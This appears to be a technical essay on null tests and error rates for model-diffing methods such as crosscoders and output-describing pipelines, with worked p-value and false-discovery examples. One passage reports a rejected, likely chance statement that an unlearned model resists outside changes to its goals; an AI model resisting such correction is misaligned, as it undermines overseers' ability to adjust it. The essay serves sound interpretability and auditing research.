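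In a toy model with 2,048 artificial concepts, the DFC found more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. The DFC's lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the more realistic case. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

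Some of the DFC's false positives were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that interpretability scores could filter out latents that match nothing. Those scores would not help with a shared concept in the wrong part of the dictionary, because its latent can be easy to interpret. The toy model could easily include a null test by setting the number of exclusive concepts to zero. Every concept in the reserved parts would then be a known error, and varying the size of those parts would show how much the errors depend on their size.

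For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken use an exclusivity score that depends on behaviour rather than decoder lengths. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear map, with a constant term, that translates activations from one model into the other. This step does not use the crosscoder.
2. Translate the latent's decoder vector with this map.
3. Steer the original model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one, using three open-ended prompts and eleven strengths from 0 to 10.
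4. Ask Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical.
5. Subtract the rating from 6, so a score of 5 means highly exclusive and a score of 1 means shared.

On two identical models, the best map leaves every vector unchanged. Both copies then receive the same steering, so the exclusivity score should be 1, its minimum, even for the reserved latents. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the map might train badly, the judge might make mistakes, and random sampling makes the copies write different text. A null run would measure the combined effect of all three. If 10% of the reserved latents scored 4 or 5 on an identical pair, a similar share in a real comparison would be very weak evidence of a difference between the models.

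Jiralerspong and Bricken did not report such a run, but they compared scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Scores for the DFC's reserved latents were concentrated at 5. Many more latents scored 1 in the comparison set from a standard crosscoder, which consisted of the 500 latents with the most extreme decoder norms for each model. Shared latents had nearly identical score distributions in both designs. This is decent evidence that the reserved latents include more real differences, but it applies only to latents that were active, had an accurate description and produced a clear steering effect. They also acknowledge that most of the latents they identify as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

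The published formula for the translation has a problem that the null test would probably miss. It multiplies the decoder vector by a matrix and then adds the map's constant term. The constant belongs in the translation of an activation, but a decoder vector is a change in activation, and the constant cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. If the code follows the formula, every translated vector contains the same extra component, which would make effects look less similar and raise the exclusivity scores. In three of the five published examples, including one about floating islands and another about legal language, the steered Qwen model repeats phrases about "the user". This may be an effect of the extra component, but it is weak evidence because strong steering often makes models repeat themselves. On an identical pair, the constant should be close to zero, so the score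 could fall to 1 even though the formula is wrong.

In general, a null test should use a score that the architecture does not fix. Kassem and colleagues do this by scoring the Delta-Crosscoder's non-shared latents. This excludes scores that automatically make a method look good, such as the relative decoder norm of latents whose two decoder vectors are tied together. Before running the test, an auditor should be able to describe a training failure that would change the score. It also helps to compute the score on an untrained crosscoder. If the result is already what the null test is supposed to show, the score can't provide much evidence.

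### Equal numbers of exclusive latents on both sides

False exclusive latents can show up as similar counts for the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly the same number of exclusive latents for each model, which is surprising when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar in both models. For instance, when they compared a base model with a chat assistant, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour.

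Crosscoders do not always produce this symmetry. In the basic toy model, the numbers on each side followed the true proportions, and the Gemma replication found far more exclusive latents for the chat model than for the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from something particular to their models or training setup.

One possible cause was the training text, whose many chat transcripts might have drawn out chatbot features in both models. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the rest were just as evenly split between the two models.

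Another explanation is that both models have the same features but use them in slightly different contexts. For example, both might have a feature for refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's version might also respond to details of the user's message. The crosscoder could then learn a separate refusal latent for each model. The researchers think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry, and it fits their simulation of two models that used the same features at different times.

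This is very close to decoupling, which adds one latent to each side every time it splits a concept. Complete shrinkage should be lopsided, because it removes the decoder vector from whichever model uses the concept more weakly. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 1,739 more chat-only latents than base-only ones, so even if every base-only latent were paired with a chat-only one, 1,739 chat-only latents would be left over. Some of these are real, but shrinkage probably explains many of the others, since Gemma's chat model has larger activations, which makes its base model more likely to lose a decoder vector.

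Minder and colleagues searched for twins directly by comparing the decoder vectors of chat-only and base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the L1 crosscoder, and a similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found none. About 60% of the 109 pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so the two models may really use those concepts differently. Pairs that are active on the same tokens are much more likely to be one concept that the crosscoder has split. The pairs are too few to account for most of the 2,132 false latents, but decoupling can also spread a concept over several latents in the other model, which this search would miss.

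If decoupling is the only fault in a null run, the counts on the two sides should be almost equal, because each split adds one latent to each side. A clear imbalance suggests another cause, such as unfinished training or mismatched activations. If the counts are nearly equal in a real comparison, that is a reason to search for twins before treating either list as differences between the models.

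## Turning repeated null runs into a threshold and an error rate

An auditor has to repeat the null run with different seeds to estimate how often a method reports false differences, or how extreme a score must be to count as evidence. The usual approach is a Monte Carlo test, which compares the real result with the results of many null runs.

### One number per run

If an auditor tests each latent in a 16,384-latent crosscoder separately, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the tests will wrongly flag about 819 latents as differences between two identical models.

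A simple solution is to reduce each run to one number, the largest distance of any latent's relative decoder norm from 0.5. In the Delta-Crosscoder's null run, where scores ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, that number is 0.008. Because the number is the maximum over all latents in both the null runs and the real run, comparing them already accounts for the search across latents.

Brain-imaging researchers do the same with voxels. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes recording the largest value in the image after each reshuffling of the data, then using those maxima to set one threshold for the whole image. This works because at least one score exceeds a threshold if and only if the largest score does, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains. A threshold for the largest score therefore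 controls the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the run.

It doesn't matter which latent has the largest score, so the method works even though latent 17 in one crosscoder has nothing to do with latent 17 in the next. But the method is strict. If the latents were independent, a 5% risk of any false positive in a run would mean a risk of only about 3 in a million for each latent.

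The number recorded from each null run should match how the auditor picks findings. An auditor who cares only about latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model should record the largest score on that side. The auditor can also test the two sides separately and split the 5% error rate between them. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations*, a study of electrode recordings from the human motor cortex, did this with 5,000 reshuffles and a limit of 0.025 in each direction.

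Rare latents that train slowly may set a threshold high enough to hide real differences among the common latents. An auditor can reasonably ignore latents below some minimum number of activations, as long as they fix the minimum beforehand and apply it to both real and null runs. Rescaling the scores can also hide a real difference. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used raw differences because dividing each difference by its variability would have made the differences under shuffled labels look larger than the real one.

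### From repeated runs to a p-value

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues set out how to apply the Monte Carlo test to interpretability methods. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the number from the real comparison and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the numbers from $B$ null runs. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the null runs at least as extreme as the real one. If the real pair were no different from a null pair, its number would be one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the $B + 1$ numbers would then be equally likely to be the largest, so the real one would come out on top with probability $1/(B+1)$.

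Suppose the real comparison gives 0.025 and 19 null runs give numbers between 0.006 and 0.019. No null run is as extreme, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one of the null runs had reached 0.027, p would be 2/20, or 0.10. With only one null run, p can't be lower than 1/2, however far apart the two numbers are, and this limit applies to anyone who uses the single published Delta-Crosscoder run as the null.

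Leaving out the 1s is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010) warn in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that many software packages return a p-value of exactly zero when no reshuffle reaches the real value. A zero is especially harmful when correcting for multiple tests, because it stays significant after any correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact for reshuffled data, and shows that adding 1 amounts to counting the original data as one of the reshuffles. In *Steering grids*, none of 200 reshuffles reached the real value, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

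The formula assumes that the real run would look like any other null run if the models did not differ. The null runs therefore need the same dictionary size, number of training steps and text as the real one. A smaller dictionary would save compute, but it would have fewer latents and usually a smaller maximum, which would make the real result look more unusual than it is. If the researchers trained five crosscoders on the real pair and kept the most striking one, each null number should also come from the most striking of five null crosscoders.

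An auditor can also use the null runs to fix a threshold in advance. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, a real result has to exceed all 19. With 99 runs, it has to exceed the fifth largest. Both thresholds have a false-positive rate of 5% on average across the sets of null runs the auditor might have drawn, but a single set of 19 can easily give a threshold that is too low. A threshold from 19 runs has about a 14% chance of having an actual false-positive rate above 10%. With 99 runs, the chance is about 2.5%.

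Some papers instead use the 95th percentile of the null results, which can be more lenient when there are few null runs. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks trained to solve physics equations. It compares each one with 20 or 23 null networks, some untrained and some trained on other equations, and trains a separate SAE on each. With 20 null values, one common method puts the 95th percentile just above the second-largest value. A result slightly above this threshold would have a p-value of 2/21, or about 0.095.

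### The dead salmon and the randomised networks

The salmon in the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The researchers presented this as an argument for correcting for multiple comparisons, because testing thousands of voxels one by one will produce some apparent responses by chance.

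Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a similar problem, but that correcting for the number of tests does not fully solve it. Researchers often compare a method's result with random guessing, but even a network with random weights can beat random guessing, because it passes on a lot of information from its input. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose computational null models, which keep the network's architecture but disrupt the mechanism under study. An auditor might randomise all the weights or only one block, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained checkpoint. These test different things, so a paper should report which one it used.

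The choice matters because a null can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* tried shuffling each physical concept across the points where it was measured, but this destroyed the smoothness of the concept, and every concept in the study then passed easily. Two identical models are another kind of null, made for questions about differences. (Whether they are the right null for a fine-tuned pair is a separate problem.)

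Méloux and colleagues tried their test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They first trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, using 1,000 sentences to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then did the same for 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from those on the random copies. The later layers still showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies, so this isn't good evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

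The second experiment predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because the test measures only what training added. Much of the information is already in the vectors that represent the individual tokens, and it survives a pass through random layers.

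For the third, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The 100 null models kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference between trained and random layers was highly significant by the final layers. If the researchers had compared the model only with random guessing, they might have credited its layers with location information that was mostly in the token vectors already.

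Méloux and colleagues treat passing such a test as only one of several requirements. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and whether the evidence rules out the alternatives. That seems right because, although beating a random network shows that training contributed something to the result, several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour could all do so.

They argue that repeating null runs often doesn't take too much compute. Many methods analyse a finished model and need no retraining, and some nulls take a single pass through the network or less. The test is valid for any number of null runs, and 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The argument is weaker for crosscoders, because each null run requires training another one. The Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens, so 19 runs would process about 3.8 billion. Reusing stored activations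 would reduce the compute, but the error rate would then apply only to the text those activations came from.

### What a clean record is worth

Sometimes the auditor already has a fixed cut-off and wants to know how often it produces a false positive. If the true rate is $r$ per run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without one is $(1 - r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

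$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 12 null runs produce no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate is about 22%. A method with that rate would still produce 12 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time.

| Null runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate per run | Smallest p-value these runs allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 12 | 22% | 0.077 |
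| 19 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.017 |
| 99 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.003 |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation to the bound.

Fujisawa and Kondo's 12 clean control crosscoders belong in the third row if all 12 were independent. Smaller numbers of control runs are common. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small clinical prediction networks to look for a relationship the researchers had planted. On the smallest networks in the main test, it found the relationship in all 12 runs, and it raised no false alarms in three runs on a network with no planted relationship. By the same formula, 12 successes in 12 runs put its sensitivity at 78% or more, but three runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

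The number of independent runs can also be smaller than it looks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on two identical copies of activations from Pythia-1.4B and found no exclusive latents, using cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9. For several of these crosscoders, this result provides little evidence about false positives, because they also had no exclusive latents on pairs that really differed. The exception was a crosscoder whose sparsity penalty adds the two decoder lengths. At its weakest penalty, it classified about 14% of latents as exclusive when comparing an earlier checkpoint of the model with the final one, so it could have failed the null test.

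That leaves three informative null runs, one for each penalty strength, all with the same seed. They show that the clean result doesn't depend on the penalty, but not how much it depends on the starting values. Other results in the paper suggest that starting values matter a lot. When the researchers trained crosscoders with a fixed sparsity budget on the identical pair using three seeds, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents in one run had a match in another, compared with 67% of the whole dictionary.

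### Thousands of latents are not thousands of runs

The formula assumes independent trials, so it shouldn't be applied to the latents of one crosscoder, which share their training text, their learning rate and any mistake in the code. If none of 16,384 latents crosses the cut-off, counting each latent as a trial gives a misleadingly low upper bound of about 0.02% per latent, whereas counting the whole run as one trial gives 95% per run.

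Suppose a fault appears in one run out of ten and produces 200 false exclusive latents when it does. The long-run rate is 20 false latents per run, or about 0.12% of the dictionary. An auditor who does a single run will see none 90% of the time and will then report an upper bound of 0.02%, about a seventh of the true rate. Training more latents would not help, because catching the fault requires more runs.

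*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a control of this kind for its test of whether removing matched latents from differently seeded SAEs has the same effect on a model's output. None of 640 deliberately shuffled pairs of latents passed. If the pairs were independent, this result would put the false-pass rate below 0.5%, but they come from far fewer SAEs. The result is therefore good evidence that the test rejects mismatched latents in those SAEs, and weaker evidence that it would do so in a newly trained one.

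Accounting for dependence between models can change a p-value substantially. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several interpretability metrics track how well 21 language models transfer skills between languages. For one metric, shuffling the scores freely among all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001. Shuffling only within model families, because models from the same family resemble each other, raised it to 0.405. Another metric was significant in both tests, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.014.

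Brain-imaging researchers avoid the problem by shuffling whole images, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring locations, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes. The equivalent for a crosscoder is to repeat the whole training run and take one number from each repeat.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Controlling the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, can be too strict when an auditor expects hundreds of real differences and can tolerate a few mistakes. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a paper on pooling brain scans from many research sites, contrasts this rate with the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything a method reports. The share counts as zero when the method reports nothing.

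The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate when the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive dependence. To keep the rate at or below $q$ over $m$ tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and reports the first $k$ findings.

For example, an auditor compares ten pairs of models, with 99 null runs for each, and gets p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.30, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.88. With $q$ at 0.05, the limit for the $k$-th p-value is $0.005k$. The fourth p-value equals its limit of 0.02, and the later ones all exceed their limits, so the auditor reports four differences. Without a correction, the auditor would report five. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value of 0.005 or less. No pair could pass, because 99 null runs can't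 give a p-value below 0.01.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied the procedure to 95 tests of what biological models learn about genes, and 63 remained significant at the 5% level.

Benjamini-Hochberg is much harder to use on the individual latents of a crosscoder. With 16,384 latents, a lone real difference would need a p-value of about 0.000003 to be detected, which would take more than 327,000 null runs. It is therefore more practical to use the largest-distance method within a run and Benjamini-Hochberg to correct across pairs of models or layers.

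*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests individual latents with less compute, but on a different question, which is whether an SAE latent carries information about the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives every latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has similar correlations with the other latents but no extra information about sentiment. A latent counts as a discovery if it is sufficiently more useful to a classifier than its knockoff is. Of 512 very active latents, 129 passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them may be false.

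Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the cut-off when its signal is weak or when another latent already carries the same information. The 10% is an average over repetitions rather than a guarantee for this list, and it depends on the knockoffs imitating the latents well.

In a null test of model diffing, the two models are identical, so every finding is false. The share of false findings is 100% in a run that reports anything and is counted as zero in a run that reports nothing. The false discovery rate is the average of this share across runs, so it equals the chance of at least one false positive. Null runs alone can't establish the false discovery rate for a real comparison, because that also depends on how many real differences there are to find.

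Dividing the average null count by the real count gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If null runs average 3 exclusive latents and the real comparison produces 60, about 5% of the 60 may be false. This assumes that the method produces as many false exclusive latents on a real pair as on an identical one. For a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, the estimate is probably much too low, because shrinkage creates false exclusive latents only when the models differ.

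## Testing methods that describe differences between model outputs

Some model-diffing methods use only the models' outputs. They collect both models' answers to the same prompts and have a language model describe how the answers differ, in statements such as "Model A uses more tables". These methods also work on models that outsiders can use only by sending prompts and receiving answers through an API.

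In a null test of such a method, both sets of answers come from the same model. The answers still differ, because a language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A crosscoder can receive exactly the same activations on both sides, but here the noise is part of the test. (Making the model always choose the most probable token would remove most of the noise and make the test far too easy.)

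People often mistake this kind of noise for a pattern. For *What's the Difference?* (2025), Hedderich, Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people to compare two groups of ten short AI-written texts. In one task, about harvests in Kansas and Kenya, the crops were the only systematic difference. Without a hint, only 25% of participants noticed it, while 54% of participants in this task reported other differences. Similarly, *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested whether language models could find the regularity in a series, and they sometimes made up patterns that contradicted the series. OpenAI's o3 did this even in cases where it had identified the pattern as wrong.

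### From answers to statements

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early version of this method. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to propose descriptions of how two sets of texts differ, then used a second model to check how often each description held in a larger sample. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two more recent versions. The first uses only language models:

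1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
3. Software groups similar differences, ignoring which model each one refers to.
4. Gemini summarises each group in one statement, and the software attributes it to the model that most of the differences point to. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

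The 65% rule removes some noise, but it is stricter for larger groups. If the two models are identical and the differences in a group are independent, a group of 20 passes about 26% of the time and a group of 100 about 0.4% of the time.

The second version adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and an SAE trained on its activations records which latents are active in each answer. The method picks the latents whose frequencies differ most between the two sets of answers, and a language model turns them into statements.

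This method searches about 61,500 labelled latents, so the largest chance difference could be substantial. If a latent is active in half of each model's 1,000 answers, its two frequencies typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance. Among 61,500 such latents, if independent, the largest difference would be nearly 10 points. The real figure should be lower because most latents are active less often and both models answer the same prompts. A null run would measure it directly, which would help interpret results such as Jiang and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, where a judge model put the top two differences at 8.6 and 5 points. The main differences they found for xAI's Grok-4, 20 and 46 points, are much less likely to be noise.

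### Why the discovery data cannot expose a false difference

Kempf and colleagues check each statement with a judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is given the statement and a pair of answers in random order, but is not told which model the statement favours. It decides which answer fits the statement better, or that neither does. The acceptance rate is the share of statements that the judge supports on the same 1,000 pairs that produced them.

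Suppose that in a null run, the first copy uses a table where the second doesn't on 42 prompts, and the second uses one where the first doesn't on 22. With enough properties to choose from, a split like this will turn up by chance. The describer writes that the first copy uses more tables, and the judge accepts the statement because it rereads the same answers and finds the same counts. The statement describes those answers correctly, but the models are identical, so new answers would show no such preference.

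A low acceptance rate still means that the describer is writing statements its own examples don't support. Kempf and colleagues treat the rate as a consistency check, and use a separate set of 500 prompts to test whether the statements generalise.

### Frequency and accuracy on two identical models

On each held-out pair $t_i$, the judge's verdict $J(h, t_i)$ on statement $h$ is 1 if it picks the model that the statement names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. Over $n$ pairs, the frequency and accuracy are

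$$f(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}}{\#\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}}$$

If the two models are identical, any pair of answers is as likely as the same pair swapped. The judge doesn't know which answer came from which copy, so verdicts of 1 and −1 are equally likely, and accuracy should be close to 50%.

Even a bad judge would average 50% on two identical models, because its mistakes add noise but don't favour either copy. Kempf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash treated nearly the same phrase, "especially for women", as a sign of a female reader in one answer and as neutral in another. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also average 50%.

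Frequency has no such null value. Two copies of a model can easily differ in how clearly they format a particular answer, and the judge's instructions discourage ties, so a false statement about formatting could apply to most of the held-out pairs.

Accuracy still varies by chance, and it varies more when a statement applies to fewer pairs. A statement that applies to 100 of the 500 held-out pairs reaches at least 60% accuracy by chance about 2.8% of the time. In a null run with 50 such statements, one or two would reach that level on average. If the statements were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 76%.

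| Held-out pairs to which the statement applies | Chance of at least 60% accuracy | Expected number among 50 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 12.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 0.0002 |

To keep the chance of any false positive among 50 statements below 5%, a statement that applies to 100 pairs needs an accuracy of at least 66%.

A statement with a low frequency can still be strong evidence of a difference. One of the model pairs that Kempf and colleagues tested was a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The statement that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 pairs of outputs, but the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. If the judge had picked at random, the probability of this result would be about 1 in 131,000.

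Combining frequency and accuracy into one score hides how likely a result is to occur by chance. Kempf and colleagues show that a measure like the one Jiang and colleagues used equals $f \times (2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1)$, where $f$ is the fraction of pairs a statement applies to and $\mathrm{acc}$ is its accuracy on those pairs. A statement that applies to 10% of pairs with perfect accuracy scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair with 55% accuracy. With 500 pairs, the first result would essentially never happen by chance, but the second would about 1.4% of the time.

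*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of average as its separability score and discards statements that score below 0.05. With 500 pairs from identical models, a statement that applies to every pair would reach 0.05 in its stated direction about 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a statement that applies to 100 pairs. The method also requires some agreement between two judges, but this doesn't protect against sampling noise, because both judges can correctly see that one copy happened to write friendlier answers. A better safeguard in the paper is a classifier trained on all the statements' scores and tested on how well it identifies which model wrote held-out answers. The classifier was right 80% of the time for Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, and it should be right about 50% of the time for two copies of either model.

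Kempf and colleagues did not test an identical pair of models, which would have helped with their hardest comparison, between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The statements describing differences between those releases had a mean accuracy of 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both methods on two fine-tuned models. They suggest that the differences between the releases are subtler or depend more on context. Some differences are certainly real, since the newer release used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and the statement about tables was right on about 55 of 57 held-out pairs. But other statements must have scored well below the average, and some of those may be noise. Comparing the older release with itself would show how many statements to expect at each accuracy when nothing has changed.

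### Blinded scoring in the side-effects pipeline

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that includes a statistical test. The pipeline groups prompts by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a statement about how they differ. A cheaper model then rates held-out answers one at a time, with the source hidden, from 0 to 100 on how well each matches the statement's description of the first model.

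The AUC, short for AUROC, is here the probability that an answer from the first model gets the higher rating, so it should be 0.5 if the models are identical. With $N$ held-out answers, half from each model, its standard deviation under the null is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{3N^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

or about 0.029 for 400 answers. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of ratings, turns each AUC into a p-value. Pope and colleagues then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the statements, with a false discovery rate of 5%.

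They first checked that the pipeline could find a known difference by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu believer or a narcissist. The pipeline recovered all 36 in each of four runs. They didn't run it without a persona, although that would have been a null test using almost the same code.

They then tested three real interventions. One trained a model on another model's reasoning, one edited ten facts, and one tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of statements that passed over three runs:

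| Prompts | Reasoning training | Fact editing | Harry Potter unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values (135 statements) | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50 statements) | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (15 statements) | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.67 |

The zero is the paper's closest thing to a null result. The mean AUC for those statements was 0.50, and Pope and colleagues take this as evidence that the pipeline does not hallucinate differences. One rejected statement was that the unlearned model more consistently resists outside changes to its goals. This could easily have alarmed a safety auditor, but its AUC was only 0.567, and the highest of 135 chance results would typically be about 0.575.

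However, the unlearned model differs from the original. On the Wikipedia prompts, it left more blanks and gave vaguer answers. On the misconception questions, the mean AUC was 0.47, below chance, and Pope and colleagues explain that a statement can describe a real difference but reverse its direction. The pipeline may therefore have missed real differences on the personality prompts, where the result was zero. Even if the two models counted as a null pair for those prompts, three clean runs would be too few to show that false positives are rare.

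A proper null test would be cheap. Pope and colleagues put the API cost at about 9 cents per statement. At that rate, a run with 135 statements would cost about $12 and 19 runs about $230, plus the cost of generating the answers.

### Same-model controls in related work

No one seems to have published a null test of a complete pipeline that finds and describes differences in outputs. The available numbers come from simpler tests that only decide whether two sets of answers have the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) frames checking which model a commercial API is really serving as a test of this kind, and requires the false-positive rate to stay at a chosen level.

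*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) includes a true same-model control. For ten versions of Llama 3 with altered toxicity, it compared each version's answers with answers from the same version under a different random seed. Each comparison used up to 4,000 samples and was repeated 24 times. Nine versions gave no false positives, and the tenth gave false positives in 2 of 24 repeats (8%). This is a good result overall, but a version with no false positives in 24 repeats could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 12%.

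*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) studies an auditor who suspects that a platform has secretly fine-tuned its model to write longer answers. When the answers came from the unchanged model, the main test raised a false alarm in 1–6% of cases, close to its 5% limit. Tests that covered a grid of possible changes raised false alarms in 8–20% of cases. A method that describes differences between outputs covers far more possibilities than a grid does, so these low rates don't apply to it.

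Hedderich and colleagues came close to running a null test on a describing method. Their tool, Spotlight, reports sets of words that are more common in one group of texts than in the other. To build benchmarks, they generated many texts from one model and prompt, split them in half, and made known changes such as swapping pronouns. Comparing the halves without these changes would have been a null test. It would be especially useful for their first benchmark, where a method succeeds if it reports any gendered pronoun, whatever else it reports. A simple word-counting method passed this benchmark with only ten texts per group. On another benchmark, the first words it reported were "to", "you", "and" and "your", so it would probably report differences between unchanged halves too.

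*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that questions two models for up to ten turns and can finish by reporting that it found no difference. This option makes a null test easy to score, because any other report about two identical models is a false positive.

### Creating a null by swapping labels

An auditor can also create a null test from existing answers by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which model's answer to label A and which to label B. Each label then covers a random mixture of both models' answers, so any consistent difference the method reports between A and B is a false positive.

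*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) runs a similar test on audits that look for the kinds of questions a model gets wrong. It shuffles the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit finds afterwards is false. Checking the patterns on held-out questions reduced the number of false reports.

Most of this would need no new model calls with the language-model pipeline of Kempf and colleagues. The grouping step doesn't use the models' names, so the auditor could flip the stored attributions and the judge's verdicts thousands of times, reapplying the 65% rule and recalculating the held-out accuracies each time. All the differences from one prompt would have to flip together, because they come from the same two answers. The results give the distribution of the highest accuracy that any statement would reach by chance.

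The shortcut doesn't test how the describer behaves when it reads two answers from the same model, so a few complete runs on real copies are still necessary. The final set of prompts also has to stay unseen until the statements are fixed. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) relies on held-out data in the same way when a language model describes how two groups of academic abstracts differ. The inference stays valid even if the model saw the abstracts during training, because it had not seen which group each one belonged to.

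## Why a pass says little about methods built to find small differences

A highly sensitive model-diffing method may magnify small differences that mean nothing. Kassem and colleagues ran their null test because of this worry, but two identical models have no small differences to magnify, so the test can't show whether the method does this.

Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose half of all sensitive methods magnify trivial differences, and the methods that do so pass the null test 95% of the time, while the rest pass 99%. A pass then raises the probability that a method doesn't magnify trivial differences from 50% to about 51%.

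### The delta loss when the true difference is zero

The delta loss penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. When two copies of one model read the same text, this difference is zero on every token, and the loss becomes

$$\lambda_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}\,\left\|(W_B - W_A)\,z_N\right\|^2$$

where $z_N$ is the code with the shared latents set to zero. Any false difference between the decoders makes this loss larger, so training pushes the two decoders together. The same term that biases the method towards finding differences in a real pair works against them in the null test.

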